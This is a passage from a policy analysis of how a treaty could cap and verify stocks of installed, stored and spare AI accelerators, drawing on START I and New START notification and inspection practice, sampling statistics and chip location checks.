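START I used a separate sub-limit, but only for the reserve that worried negotiators most. The US State Department's *START Treaty* gives a limit of 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers for each side and a separate limit of 250 on non-deployed missiles for mobile launchers. No more than 125 of those 250 could be for launchers on railcars. If D is the number of deployed missiles and bombers and M the number of non-deployed missiles of mobile types:

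D ≤ 1,600

M ≤ 250

A country with only 1,000 deployed missiles and bombers still could not store more than 250 mobile missiles. It also could not have more than 110 non-deployed mobile launchers, of which no more than 18 could be on railcars.

START I set no overall limit on spare missiles for silos or submarines, although it allowed only two or four spares of each type at a silo base. According to the official US analysis of the treaty, also published by FAS, limits of this kind were meant to prevent rapid reloading and to stop a country from adding to its deployed force with missiles that the main limits didn't cover. Under the treaty's definitions, which FAS also publishes, a reload was rapid if it took less than 12 hours for a silo or four hours for a mobile launcher. The analysis also describes the limit of 250 as the only part of the treaty that required anyone to destroy missiles.

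The limit applied to types of missile, regardless of how the owner planned to use each one. The treaty listed the Peacekeeper as a mobile type, so spare Peacekeepers counted toward the limit of 250, even though the United States had never deployed the missile on a mobile launcher or tested it from one.

A chip treaty could likewise limit only the stored accelerators that could be put to use soonest, such as those in complete racks of recent models, and leave older ones and loose boards unlimited. Inspectors would have fewer items to count. But an owner could take a rack apart and store its server trays separately, so the limit would have to cover trays as well.

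START I also restricted where spare missiles could be kept. New storage sites had to be at least 100 kilometers from silo bases, to make reloading slower. A similar rule would do little to slow the use of stored chips, because the drive would add only hours to an installation that takes weeks.

The treaty's limit on storage and repair sites would be more useful. Each country could have no more than 50, because inspectors had a fixed number of visits and could not have been confident in the count if the number of sites were unlimited. In September 1990, neither country had more than ten.

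### Gathering chips and switching them off

A fifth option is to control what happens to the chips instead of limiting how many a country has. Scher and colleagues took this approach in their 2025 draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. It would bring nearly all AI chips into declared facilities, where inspectors would either monitor their use or verify that the chips were off.

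After gathering its chips, each country would give an international technical body a register of their type, number, location, connections and, where available, serial numbers, and would update it at least every 90 days. Countries would need the body's approval for every transfer, and the body could order a country to use fewer sites if there were too many to monitor. The rules might, for example, require that inspectors can reach any cluster within 12 hours from an airport with international flights.

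If the technical body decided it could not rule out prohibited use at a site, the owner would have to power off the hardware there, and inspectors or approved equipment would keep checking that it stayed off. New chips would be monitored from the factory until they were installed at a declared site.

Owners would keep their chips. The online notes to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, a book that argues for such a treaty, say that large data centers could stay where they are, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger facility and use them remotely. The notes also suggest gathering chips in stages, with countries declaring sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days and those with more than 10,000 in the next 30. This would suit inspectors who are still building capacity, but give governments more time to hide the smaller sites.

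Countries A and B could both comply with the draft without giving up any chips. Country A would have to declare the warehouse that holds its 150,000 stored chips, and Country B could run all 750,000 of its installed chips if inspectors could verify what those chips were running. Under the draft, chips that inspectors can't monitor have to stay off, so owners have a reason to help develop better monitoring.

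Its weakness is that a government that expelled the inspectors could restart a chip left switched off in its slot almost at once, whereas a boxed rack would take weeks to install. The position rule counts a switched-off chip in its slot as installed for this reason. Scher and colleagues rely instead on gathering chips at known sites, where other countries can more easily watch them and, if necessary, disable them. They expect this threat to deter a country from restarting the chips. That might work between countries that can credibly threaten each other's data centers, but it makes the agreement depend on a willingness to use force or sabotage.

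The draft does allow one limit on numbers, a cap on the world's yearly production of AI chips. Its governing council, led by the United States and China, could set the cap to prevent stockpiling, while allowing enough production to replace old chips and for "modest expansion." Member countries could usually sell chips to each other, so the cap would limit the world's stock without limiting any one country's share.

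Unlike the tank treaty, the draft makes no allowance for retired equipment. It counts a broken chip until its destruction is certified, and this stricter rule could be combined with any of the four ceilings.

### One ceiling or several?

A single ceiling needs the fewest definitions. Negotiators would have to agree on what counts as an AI chip, whose total it belongs to and when it stops counting, but not on how to define a powered slot, a storage site or a spare. Owners would gain nothing by relabeling stored chips as spares or emptying slots before a count, and inspectors could concentrate on looking for undeclared chips.

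The tank treaty itself used a single ceiling for aircraft and helicopters. One plausible reason is that an aircraft can fly from a storage site to the front within hours, so storing it would not reassure other countries. The same argument applies to a stored chip with a free slot nearby, but it is weaker if the owner still has to build a data center to run the chip.

A single ceiling has to limit both ownership and use. Suppose the parties want no more than 700,000 chips running in each country. If they set the ceiling at 700,000, Country A would be 108,000 over it while running only 650,000, and might have to destroy chips that only lack electricity. If they set it at 800,000 to allow for those chips, either country could run all 800,000. Nested ceilings would let a country keep idle chips until power is available without breaching the limit on use.

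Dividing the total also shows how many chips each country holds in reserve. If each country reported only its total, nobody could tell from the figures that B was running 100,000 more chips than A, or that A could run 23% more chips once it had enough slots.

But visibility doesn't require more than one ceiling. The parties could agree on a single limit of 800,000 chips and still require each country to report how many were installed, stored and spare. Listing a chip in the wrong category would then be a reporting error, and would not put anyone over a ceiling. The disadvantage is that if A suddenly installed its whole reserve, B would see it but have no grounds to object. The choice between one ceiling and two therefore depends largely on whether the parties want that to be a violation.

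Whether a lower ceiling on installed chips is worthwhile also depends on how accurately inspectors can count them. The nested ceilings in the example are 100,000 chips apart. If inspectors could establish the number of installed chips only to within 15%, they could not distinguish a country with 700,000 installed from one that had installed all 800,000. The lower ceiling would then add definitions but not much protection, and a single ceiling with reporting by status would be better.

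If the counts are accurate enough, nested ceilings seem preferable. They limit use directly, allow for delays in construction and don't encourage A to install chips it would otherwise leave in boxes. Separate sub-limits are harder to justify, because they need the most definitions and penalize a country for having a large reserve even when it runs relatively few chips. A slot ceiling would be more useful alongside a limit on chips than in place of one.

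### A spare limit that moves with the installed total

A fixed spare limit suits only countries of a certain size. The example's limit of 20,000 spares is 2.9% of 700,000 installed chips, which is close to the share a large cluster needs if technicians replace whole trays. Under the same limit, a country with 50,000 installed chips could hold 20,000 chips as spares, equal to 40% of its installed total.

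A percentage of installed chips avoids this. If r is the percentage, the rule is P ≤ r × I:

| Spare limit | Country A could hold | Country B could hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6,500 | 7,500 |
| 2% | 13,000 | 15,000 |
| 3% | 19,500 | 22,500 |

Each country has 8,000 spares, so both would exceed a 1% limit but comply with a 2% limit. Small countries would need a minimum allowance, because small clusters need proportionally more spares. The tank treaty's wording for retired equipment, a percentage or a fixed number, "whichever is greater," would work here too. The minimum should apply to each country, because a minimum for each site would let owners increase their allowance by splitting their chips among more sites, much as START I allowed more spare missiles to a country with more bases.

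If the spare limit is a percentage of installed chips, an accident can also put a country in violation. Suppose a cooling failure breaks 10,000 of Country A's installed chips, and A sends them for repair. Its installed total falls to 640,000, which lowers a 2% spare limit to 12,800. Its spare pool rises to 18,000 because the pool includes chips under repair, so A would be 5,200 over the limit.

A better rule would count the excess as stored. Under nested ceilings, the treaty could exempt spares up to 2% of installed chips from the total and count any above that:

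I + S + (P − 0.02 × I, if positive) ≤ 800,000

Before the accident, Country A's total under this rule is exactly 800,000, so it complies. Afterward:

640,000 + 150,000 + (18,000 − 12,800) = 795,200

It still complies, but the real ceiling is slightly higher, since a country with 700,000 installed chips could own 814,000. Leaving spares in the total, as the original nested ceilings do, would be even simpler because nobody would have to decide whether a chip was a spare. Owners would, however, have to leave room under the total for spares needed in repairs.

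### Grace periods for chips awaiting power

Under nested ceilings, chips waiting for power already don't count toward the limit on use. A grace period matters more under separate sub-limits, where ordinary deliveries could fill the allowance for stored chips. A country that replaces its 700,000 installed chips every five years receives 140,000 a year. If each waits six months for a slot, about 70,000 are in storage at any time, which leaves room for 10,000 more under the limit of 80,000 stored chips.

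The treaty could exempt each chip from the storage limit for, say, its first 90 days after leaving the factory, but it should still count new chips toward the overall ceiling. At Amazon's expected rate of 72,000 accelerators a month, a 90-day exemption would cover 216,000 chips, more than a quarter of the 800,000. The exemption should also be tied to each chip's unique identifier and run only once. Otherwise an owner could restart it by selling the chip to a subsidiary or moving it between warehouses.

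Ninety days will often be too short, because utilities and builders miss their deadlines. The treaty could allow an extension if the owner named the hall the chips were going to and showed that construction was under way. It would also need to limit how many chips could wait for the same hall, or an owner could use one unfinished building to justify extensions for several times as many chips as it would hold.

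A different deadline could apply to racks already bolted down in a hall without power. Under the position rule these racks count as stored, so an owner could fit out a whole building and leave it unpowered indefinitely. START I dealt with a similar problem by limiting how long slow construction could keep a new silo out of the count. According to the US State Department, a new silo counted as containing a deployed missile once its excavation and concrete work were complete, or 12 months after digging began, whichever came first.

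A chip treaty could count such racks as installed when their hall first received power or 12 months after they arrived, whichever came first. One building like those at Abilene, with about 46,000 accelerators, would use up nearly all of Country A's room for 50,000 more installed chips. If the utility was late, A could avoid the deadline by moving the racks to a declared storage site. The move would be expensive and inconvenient for a company with a genuine delay, but it would also mean the racks needed weeks of work before they could run their first job.

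## How would a change of status be reported?

Separate ceilings for installed and stored chips work only if governments find out when chips move from one category to the other. Under New START, the two countries reported changes in the status of their arms through notifications, short standard messages sent between government offices called Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. A chip treaty could use almost the same fields in its messages, but the number of changes to report would be a difficulty, because a country with a million accelerators might replace hundreds of them a day.

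### New START's deadlines

Part Four of the treaty's Protocol set out what each country had to report and when:

- a full set of data within 45 days of the treaty's entry into force, then an update every six months, due within 30 days of the end of the period
- most changes in that data, within five days
- the departure of a solid-fueled missile from its factory, at least 48 hours beforehand
- the elimination or conversion of a weapon, at least 30 days before it began, then within five days of its start and of its completion

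The US government's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* for 2024 explains that the duty to report changes expressly covered moves between deployed and non-deployed status. The 48 hours' notice required before a missile left the factory gave the other side time to watch it leave, for example by satellite.

Warheads were the exception to the five-day rule. Every six months, each country declared how many it had on its land-based missiles, on its submarine-launched missiles and at each base, but it did not notify the other country when a crew added or removed one. The other country could still infer some changes from the missile notices, since a missile's warheads stopped counting when the missile went into storage.

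### One missile, six messages

The form for a change in data, which the U.S. Department of Defense has published, asked for:

- the type and category of the item
- the location and its coordinates, with the name of the submarine or the designation of the launcher where relevant
- the unique identifiers, in separate lists for deployed and non-deployed items
- the change in number, with a plus or minus sign, and the new total
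- the facility changed, where applicable
- the date of the change

The sender could give the reason for a change in a remarks field. Each message had its own number and cited any earlier message about the same event. One message could report several changes, which was useful because loading a missile also changed the status of its silo.

Suppose a factory finishes a solid-fueled missile intended for an empty silo. The rules would produce roughly these messages:

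| Event | What the message reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The missile leaves the factory | Type, number of missiles, identifier, factory and date | 48 hours before |
| It arrives at a storage facility | Non-deployed missiles there: +1 | 5 days after |
| It leaves for the missile base | Non-deployed missiles at the storage facility: −1 | 5 days after |
| A crew loads it into the silo | Deployed missiles at the base: +1; the silo becomes deployed | 5 days after |
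| A crew lifts it out for maintenance | One missile and one silo become non-deployed | 5 days after |
| It moves to a repair facility | Non-deployed missiles: −1 at the base, +1 at the repair facility | 5 days after |

The owner could combine some of these notifications if the events were close together. Every notification used the same identifier for the missile, so the other side could follow it from the factory to the repair shop. If the owner skipped a notification, the missile would not be at its listed location, which was itself a violation.

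### How the notifications stopped

By 1 February 2023 the two countries had exchanged 25,449 notifications, according to the State Department figure quoted in *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023). TASS gave a slightly lower total of 25,311 for the same date. The treaty had then been in force for almost exactly 12 years:

25,449 ÷ 12 ≈ 2,120 a year

That is about six a day from both countries combined. The total includes messages of every kind, such as messages about inspection plans and bomber flights abroad. The rate was not much lower in the first year, when there were 1,800 notifications, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New START*.

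On 28 February 2023 Russia formally notified the United States that it was suspending the treaty, and it stopped sending data and notifications the same day. The United States responded in stages, according to the U.S. State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023). It withheld its own six-monthly data on 30 March, after confirming that Russia would not send any. It kept sending day-to-day notifications, including updates on the status and location of missiles and launchers, until 1 June. Between those dates it published its overall totals, a small part of the data it had withheld.

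The two countries continued to announce missile launches and major exercises under separate agreements from 1988 and 1989. TASS reports that they agreed in June 2023 to keep doing so.

Without notifications or inspections, the United States could no longer confirm that Russia was within the limit of 1,550 warheads. In its report for 2024, the United States expressed high confidence that Russia had not exceeded the limits on a large scale that year, but said Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number at times. It also acknowledged that notifications and inspections would not have removed all the uncertainty.

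A halt of notifications like this would probably damage a chip treaty more than it damaged New START, because satellites can't track boxed chips as they can silos and submarines. The United States took three months to stop its own notifications, and in that time a country with empty slots might install its whole reserve and have it running.

### A form for accelerators

Most of New START's fields would carry over to chips:

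| Field | What the owner would enter |
|---|---|
| Number and reference | The message's own number and that of any earlier message about the same items |
| Type | The chip model, and whether it is in a rack, tray or module or is loose |
| Location | The site and its coordinates, then the hall and slot or the storage building |
| Unique identifiers | One for each accelerator, in separate lists for installed, stored and spare |
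| Change in number | Plus or minus for each status, in accelerators and H100-equivalents, with new totals for the site |
| Owner and country | The company that owns the chips, and the country whose ceiling they count toward |
| Date | The day of the change |
| Remarks | The reason, such as delivery, failure or destruction |

The lists of identifiers could be short. When a rack left the assembly plant, its maker would list all 72 accelerators under one rack number. Later messages could include only that number until somebody changed a part.

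The treaty would need a second, simpler form for halls, because racks already in place count as installed once their hall first receives power. For a building like those at Abilene, one message could change the status of about 46,000 accelerators from stored to installed.

A GB300 rack might go through the following changes:

| Event | Installed | Stored | Spare pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rack leaves the assembly plant | 0 | +72 | 0 |
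| It arrives at a warehouse | 0 | 0 (new location) | 0 |
| Workers put it into powered slots in a data hall | +72 | −72 | 0 |
| A chip fails and a technician removes its tray | −4 | 0 | +4 |
| The technician inserts a spare tray | +4 | 0 | −4 |
| A repair shop replaces the failed chip with a newly made one and destroys the old one | 0 | 0 | 0 (one identifier replaces another) |

Swapping the trays does not change any total, so owners who reported only totals would have nothing to report, even though four accelerators in the rack had been replaced. An inspector who later opened the rack would find the identifiers of four accelerators that the database still listed as being on a shelf. The repair shop's work also changes an identifier without changing any total.

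New START required warheads to be reported only every six months, and a chip treaty could require owners to report the condition of their spares on the same schedule. Inspectors would want to know how many spares work and how many are broken so they could test an owner's claimed failure rate, but they don't need those figures every day.

### The number of messages

Suppose a country has one million installed accelerators. At the pessimistic failure rate of 9% a year, technicians remove:

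1,000,000 × 0.09 ÷ 365 ≈ 250 a day

Removed accelerators are usually replaced, so an owner who reported each removal and each replacement separately would send about 500 messages a day, or 180,000 a year. That is around 85 times the average number of notifications the two countries together sent each year under New START. If technicians replaced whole trays, the number of messages would be the same, but each would cover four accelerators.

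New START's form could not number this many messages. Its serial numbers stop at 9,999 a year for each country, and its item counts stop at 999, or fewer than 14 full racks. A 1% failure rate, which is more realistic for permanent failures, would still produce 10,000 removals a year, one more than the serial numbers allow.

New hardware involves more chips but fewer separate events. If the country replaces its accelerators every five years, about 550 arrive and 550 leave each day, or about eight racks of 72 in each direction.

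Software could easily send 500 messages a day, but people would find it harder to notice anything unusual in them. If one message in a thousand contained a mistake, there would be an error about every two days, usually a mistyped label or a late entry. New START let a country ask for clarification of an unclear message, which is reasonable when six arrive a day. With chips, a government could hide a real violation among hundreds of innocent corrections.

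A five-day deadline also leaves the records slightly out of date. At any time, technicians might have removed up to 1,250 trays that they have not yet reported. These trays would hold 5,000 accelerators, or half a percent of the country's total. That is small compared with the gap of 100,000 between the ceilings in the earlier example.

### Fewer messages and what they would miss

Individual notices give the fullest record, but they would arrive after the change. That delay matters little for a broken chip but a lot for a large installation. At the pace xAI expanded Colossus, about 1,090 chips a day, an owner could install about 5,500 before the first notice was due.

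Reporting by rack would require far fewer messages, but it would miss changes inside the racks. An owner could take two of the eighteen trays out of each of 1,000 racks and use them elsewhere. The records would still show 1,000 full racks, even though 8,000 accelerators, enough to fill 111 racks, were missing.

A site could instead send one message every five days covering everything that had moved. If the message gave only the net change, it would not show when new models had replaced old ones. Swapping 10,000 H100s for 10,000 GB300s leaves the number of accelerators unchanged but raises the site's computing power by 15,000 H100-equivalents. Listing the identifiers and models would reveal the swap but make the message longer.

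A threshold would exempt small changes. Suppose sites had to report only when their installed total changed by at least 1,000. A country with 100 sites could add 999 accelerators at each, or 99,900 in all, without reporting any of them. The treaty could apply the threshold to the country's total instead, but then each company would need to know what the others had installed to tell whether a report was due. In practice, the companies would have to report every change to their own government, which would send a report only when the country's total had changed by enough.

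The last option is a register that owners keep up to date and the other government can read at any time. The draft by Scher and colleagues has a register updated every 90 days. A live one would remove the need for most messages, and companies could feed it from the inventory software they already use. But if it showed only the current position, an owner could move 50,000 accelerators into a hall, run them for two weeks, move them out again and correct the entries before anyone looked. The register would therefore need to keep every entry with its date and prevent owners from deleting any. It would also be a tempting target for hackers, since it would show where nearly every important chip in the country was.

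None of these methods would reveal chips that their owners had never declared, so inspectors and intelligence agencies would have to find them.

A sensible system would probably treat large moves and repairs differently:

- at least 14 days' notice before an owner moves more than, say, 1,000 accelerators out of storage
- a message from each site every five days, listing whole racks that have arrived, left or changed status
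- a monthly list of repairs from each site, with identifiers
- a full exchange of data every six months

Scher and colleagues propose the same notice period for all movements of AI chips. Applying it only to large movements would spare owners from waiting two weeks to replace a tray. The threshold should apply to the total an owner takes out of storage in a month, so that companies can't avoid it by splitting a large move into small ones.

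The monthly list should cover only one-for-one replacements by the same model. Otherwise an owner could expand a site and report the new accelerators as replacements. Any change that raised the site's installed total would go into the five-day message.

If the country's million accelerators were at 20 sites:

20 × 73 five-day messages + 20 × 12 monthly lists = 1,700 a year

That is close to the 1,800 notifications the United States and Russia exchanged in New START's first year, not counting notices for factories and large moves. Each message would be much longer than a missile notice but would arrive on a predictable date and in a format that software could check.

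### What the reports would reveal to competitors

Companies would object that these reports expose their plans. If a company reported filling a hall with 46,000 new accelerators in March, a competitor that saw the report would know roughly when the company could start training a larger model, and might bring forward its own release. Stored totals would also reveal things competitors would like to know, such as how many racks Amazon had secured and how long those racks would wait for power.

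Repair lists would disclose how often each model of chip breaks, which rival chip designers could use in their sales pitches.

Epoch AI's estimates already make some of this information public for the largest sites, but they are approximate and cover a minority of the world's chips. Mandatory reports would be exact and cover almost all of the world's chips.

Reports of a change of status need not be public. Under START I, the parties agreed to keep some notices confidential, including notices of changes in the treaty's main data. The list is in the U.S. State Department's *Annex 1 to Notification Protocol*, which the parties added in 1994. Other notices could become public after three months.

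Keeping the reports confidential would protect American companies from each other, but not necessarily from Chinese companies. In nuclear arms control, the competitor was the other government, which the notices were meant to inform. Under a chip treaty, the government receiving the reports would also have companies to promote. Chinese officials could pass an American company's installation dates to a Chinese laboratory, and American officials could pass Chinese dates to an American one. An international body could receive the details and give governments only the totals for each country, but both governments would have to trust its staff and computer security.

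A three-month delay in reporting would hide a company's plans for much of the time that they were sensitive, but it would also give a country time to install a large reserve of accelerators before anyone else heard about it. Delay is therefore acceptable for repairs and for details such as which hall the accelerators are in, but not for a large move out of storage.

As a compromise, the company could submit an encrypted entry on time and release the key three months later, or earlier if an inspector selects that entry for a check. Nobody else could read the entry until the key was released, and the company couldn't change it after submitting it. The total number of accelerators installed at each site would still have to be readable immediately, because that figure serves as the warning.

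### Reporting duties in the Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would create a narrower duty to report chip movements. It is meant to stop smuggling of advanced chips, especially to China. Under a revised draft published by the House Rules Committee, anyone with a license or other authorization to export such chips would have to report promptly if they learned from credible information that a chip was somewhere other than its authorized location. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, calls this mandatory reporting of potential diversion.

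The bill would also require a way to verify where exported chips are. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the draft's three possibilities as inspections, location signals from the chips, and attestations, in which companies vouch for the location. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Congressman Bill Foster, who cosponsored the bill, said in November that representatives of Nvidia, which belongs to the association, had told him privately that the company could carry them out. Nvidia has not confirmed this.

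These duties would differ from treaty notifications in two ways. They apply to chips sent abroad, so they would not cover the racks that Amazon stores at its American sites. The reporting duty also concerns only chips in the wrong place, so an exported rack could move from a warehouse to a data hall at its approved site, changing from stored to installed, without triggering a report. Still, companies that had to verify the location of every exported chip would build up some of the records that a treaty would need.

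The bill was not yet law in late 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March, and *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported in July that the Senate planned to include it in the annual defense bill. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) reported that it was still under negotiation on 18 November, with the final text expected in December. Even if it passes, companies will not have to comply immediately, because the text filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would give the Commerce Department 270 days just to propose rules for verifying location.

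## How could inspectors check which chips are installed and which are stored?

At a known site, inspectors could tell installed chips from stored ones mostly by looking at them, counting them and sealing crates, much as New START's inspectors checked missiles. Chips that report their location could help inspectors check the installed ones, but a boxed chip can't report anything because it has no electricity. An undeclared store is the hardest violation to catch, because visiting a declared site would not reveal it.

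### New START's inspections

New START allowed each country 18 inspections a year. Up to ten were Type One inspections, at operating bases for missiles, submarines and bombers. Up to eight were Type Two inspections, at storage and repair facilities, test ranges and other places that mainly held non-deployed arms. START I had allowed 28, but the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation considers the two totals equivalent, because a single Type One inspection could cover data that had taken two visits to check under START I.

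A Type One inspection of a silo base went roughly like this:

1. The inspecting country gave at least 32 hours' notice that a team of up to ten would land at an agreed airport. It didn't yet name the base.
2. Within four hours of landing, the team leader named the base.
3. Within another hour, the base had to stop moving missiles, or anything large enough to contain one, and stop opening silo doors.
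4. The host had 24 hours from the naming of the base to get the team there.
5. On arrival, the escorts gave the inspectors the current figures for the base, including the number of warheads on each missile.
6. The inspectors chose one deployed missile, to count its warheads, and one non-deployed launcher, to confirm that it was empty.
7. They read the unique identifiers on missiles and compared them with the database.

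If fewer than half of the base's deployed missiles were present, the team could choose another base or go home without using up an inspection. At a storage site, a Type Two team had 24 hours to check the number and types of missiles against the declared data.

An inspection team could bring tape measures, flashlights, compasses and 100 tamper-proof seals. Only the host could take photographs, at the inspectors' request.

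Few missiles were ever opened this way. If all ten Type One inspections went to missile bases, the inspectors would see the warheads on ten missiles a year. Suppose a country had put extra warheads on 5% of its missiles. The chance that ten random choices would include at least one of them is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

That is enough to make a cheater worry about being caught, but the treaty also relied on satellites, notifications and identifiers. The Center quotes a Senate committee that expected all of these together to give the United States a reasonable understanding of whether each Russian missile or bomber was "deployed or in maintenance."

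Much of this timetable would work for chip inspections. The host learned which site the team would visit only an hour before movement there had to stop. At the pace of xAI's Colossus expansion, a host could install about 45 accelerators in that hour.

The rule about large containers would work less well for chips than for missiles. Few vehicles can carry a missile, but a GB300 server tray would fit in the trunk of a car, so inspectors would have to search every vehicle that left. A treaty could let small vehicles leave unsearched, since a large diversion would still need trucks. For example, the trays from Country B's 1,000 boxed racks weigh about 520 tonnes, or 26 truckloads of 20 tonnes each.

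### Visits to data halls

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that physical inspections could begin immediately. Inspectors would visit data centers, count the chips and set up security cameras, mainly to make sure declared chips don't leave. The obstacle is that governments and companies might refuse access.

Counting by sample would be accurate enough for two ceilings. Suppose Country A has 720,000 powered slots and declares that 650,000 of them, or 90.3%, hold chips. Inspectors check 1,000 slots at random. The standard error of their estimate is:

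√(0.903 × 0.097 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.94 percentage points

The 95% margin is about twice that, or 13,000 chips either way. The ceilings in the earlier example were 100,000 chips apart, so inspectors could easily distinguish a country at the lower ceiling from one that had installed every chip it owned. But the sample has to cover the whole country. If A had 20 data centers, inspectors would need 20 visits for the data centers alone, which is more than New START allows in a year, and they would still have to visit the warehouses.

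An owner gains only by understating its installed total, so inspectors can work faster by concentrating on the slots it declares empty. To exceed the ceiling of 700,000 in secret, A would have to fill more than 50,000 of its 70,000 "empty" slots. Inspectors who checked three slots chosen at random from its list of empty slots would then have about a 98% chance of finding at least one hidden chip. They would also have to walk through each hall and count the racks, in case the owner had left some slots off the list.

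Baker expects companies to fear that inspections will expose data and software to spies, but thinks this fear would be manageable if secure, privacy-preserving ways to inspect chips were developed first. Those methods are mainly for finding out what a chip is doing. An inspector can check whether a chip is in a slot by looking at a label and a cable, so this part of a treaty could probably start sooner.

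Baker roughly estimates that the direct cost of inspecting data centers would be no more than what states have accepted for nuclear inspections. Baker assumes the rules apply to large-scale AI development in data centers, so inspecting many warehouses as well would raise the cost.

### Electricity and heat

Meters could keep watch between visits. Suppose a company declares 30,000 GB300s in one hall. The most they and their supporting equipment should draw, before cooling, is:

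30,000 × 1,944 W × 1.14 ≈ 66 MW

The meter gives a minimum number of chips but no maximum. If it reads 80 megawatts, the hall must contain at least 36,000 accelerators, and the owner would have to explain the reading. A lower reading doesn't rule out a larger number. If the accelerators averaged 41.6% of full power, like the university cluster described earlier, about 72,000 could run in the same hall without exceeding 66 megawatts.

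Inspectors would need their own sealed meter on every electricity supply, including any on-site generators. Thermal cameras outside could provide a rougher check without access to the building, because nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat. They could at least show that a hall declared empty was running.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes using power sensors to estimate how much computing a cluster has done and check whether its declared work adds up to that amount. Owners could fit the sensors to existing hardware, but the method still has unsolved technical problems and would probably also need separate computers that both sides trust to analyze the results. If a treaty only sorts chips into installed and stored, inspectors have an easier job and could do without this analysis.

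### Signed messages from chips

A chip can identify itself if its maker has built in a private key, a secret number that never leaves the chip. An inspector's server sends the chip a random number, and the chip uses the key to return a signature that no other chip could produce. A correct reply shows that the chip has power and a connection at that moment.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that anyone who extracts a chip's key can imitate that chip from another location, so the method depends on better protection against tampering. The method would work with newly made chips, or with a second processor added beside existing ones. One design for an added processor could also control which other chips a chip communicates with, and its enclosure could destroy the chip if someone tried to open the enclosure. According to the same report, a version of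 this design could be ready in less than two years and then fitted to existing chips.

Baker and colleagues note that some security features of this kind are already common in AI chips, but they see severe difficulties in using them between rival states, partly because one side may not trust the other's suppliers. Insecure chips might have to be replaced. They expect that, without substantial further research, a determined state could get around both the built-in features and the attached devices.

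A reply shows that a chip is running, but even a perfect system could not show why a chip fails to reply. The chip could be boxed, broken or switched off, or its owner could have disconnected it from the inspectors' server while continuing to use it. An owner with 50,000 secretly installed chips would block their replies. The treaty would have to require every declared chip either to reply or to be somewhere inspectors can check by hand.

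### Counting crates

Baker points out that uranium and plutonium are unusually easy for nuclear inspectors to track because they are fairly rare and emit radiation. Chip inspectors would lack this advantage, since a rack in a crate gives off no heat, radio signal or radiation.

Stored chips would need older methods. On a first visit, inspectors could count every crate in a declared store, scan the identifiers, open a random sample and put a numbered seal on each crate. On later visits they would mostly check the seals, because a broken seal would show that someone had opened the crate. Cameras at the doors would record anything that left between visits. A limit on doors, like the tank treaty's limit of three equipment gates per storage site, would reduce the number of cameras needed.

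Sealing crates is easier in a reserve that sits still than in a busy warehouse. Country B's 1,000 crates would need 1,000 seals, ten times as many as a New START team could bring, but they would have to be applied only once. Amazon expected to receive about 1,000 racks every month, so inspectors would have to be stationed at its warehouses, or Amazon's staff would have to apply the seals on camera.

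An owner might also copy the labels and fill the crates with scrap. Weighing would catch an empty crate, or one missing two trays, which would be 58 kilograms too light, but scrap can weigh the right amount. To detect scrap, inspectors could take a tray from one of the crates and run it on a test bench. A tray draws 7.8 kilowatts, so this is much easier than starting a whole rack, which draws 140. If the chip has a private key, it can sign a message during the test. If it also keeps a protected log of its activity, one use Baker and colleagues see for on-chip features, the log could show whether a supposedly stored chip had been running the week before.

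### How many crates to open

Suppose that 1% of the crates in a very large declared store are empty because the owner has taken the racks out and is running them elsewhere. Each randomly chosen crate has a 99% chance of being full. The chance that 300 crates are all full is:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%

So opening 300 crates finds at least one empty crate with about 95% probability, whether the store has 10,000 crates or a million. The chance is a little higher in a small store. If ten of Country B's 1,000 crates were empty, opening 300 would find at least one with about 97% probability.

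A New START team of ten would find it hard to open 300 crates in a day. It could split into at most five pairs, and each pair would have to open 60 crates in 24 hours, or one every 24 minutes without breaks.

Fortunately, a treaty rarely needs to detect a loss of 1%. For Country B that is ten racks, or 720 accelerators. Larger violations need much smaller samples:

| Share of crates empty | Crates to open for a 95% chance of finding one |
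|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 10% | 29 |
| One third | 8 |

If a country declares 650,000 accelerators installed and 150,000 stored, it can exceed a ceiling of 700,000 installed only by secretly running more than 50,000 of the stored ones, which would leave over a third of its crates empty. Inspectors who opened eight crates at random would have about a 95% chance of finding an empty one. If the country instead declared 690,000 installed and 110,000 stored, it could exceed the ceiling by secretly running just over 10,000, about 9% of its stored accelerators, and inspectors would have to open 32 crates for the same chance of detection.

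These figures hold only if the owner can't predict which crates the inspectors will choose or refill them in time, so the freeze on movement matters. The inspectors must also choose from the country's whole declared list. Otherwise, a country with several stores might move the same full crates from one to the next ahead of the inspectors. Unique seals would make this difficult, as would freezing movement at every store in the country while inspectors visited one.

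Inspectors who choose crates from the list can find ones that are missing or empty, but they won't find crates that were left off the list. To find those, they should also pick crates from the warehouse floor and check that each one is listed.

### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

The US debate over smuggled chips has produced a more ambitious idea, which is to check a chip's location remotely. A server sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away. Slow equipment can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but it can seem closer only if someone has copied its cryptographic key.

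TechSpot's *US politicians want to track Nvidia chips smuggled to China* cites former engineer Tim Fist as saying that timing a chip's replies can locate it to within a country. That would help counter smuggling and determine which country's ceiling a chip counts toward. The method can't distinguish installed chips from stored ones by location, because moving a chip five kilometers from a data hall to a warehouse changes the reply time by only about 0.05 milliseconds, and a chip that is off can't reply at all.

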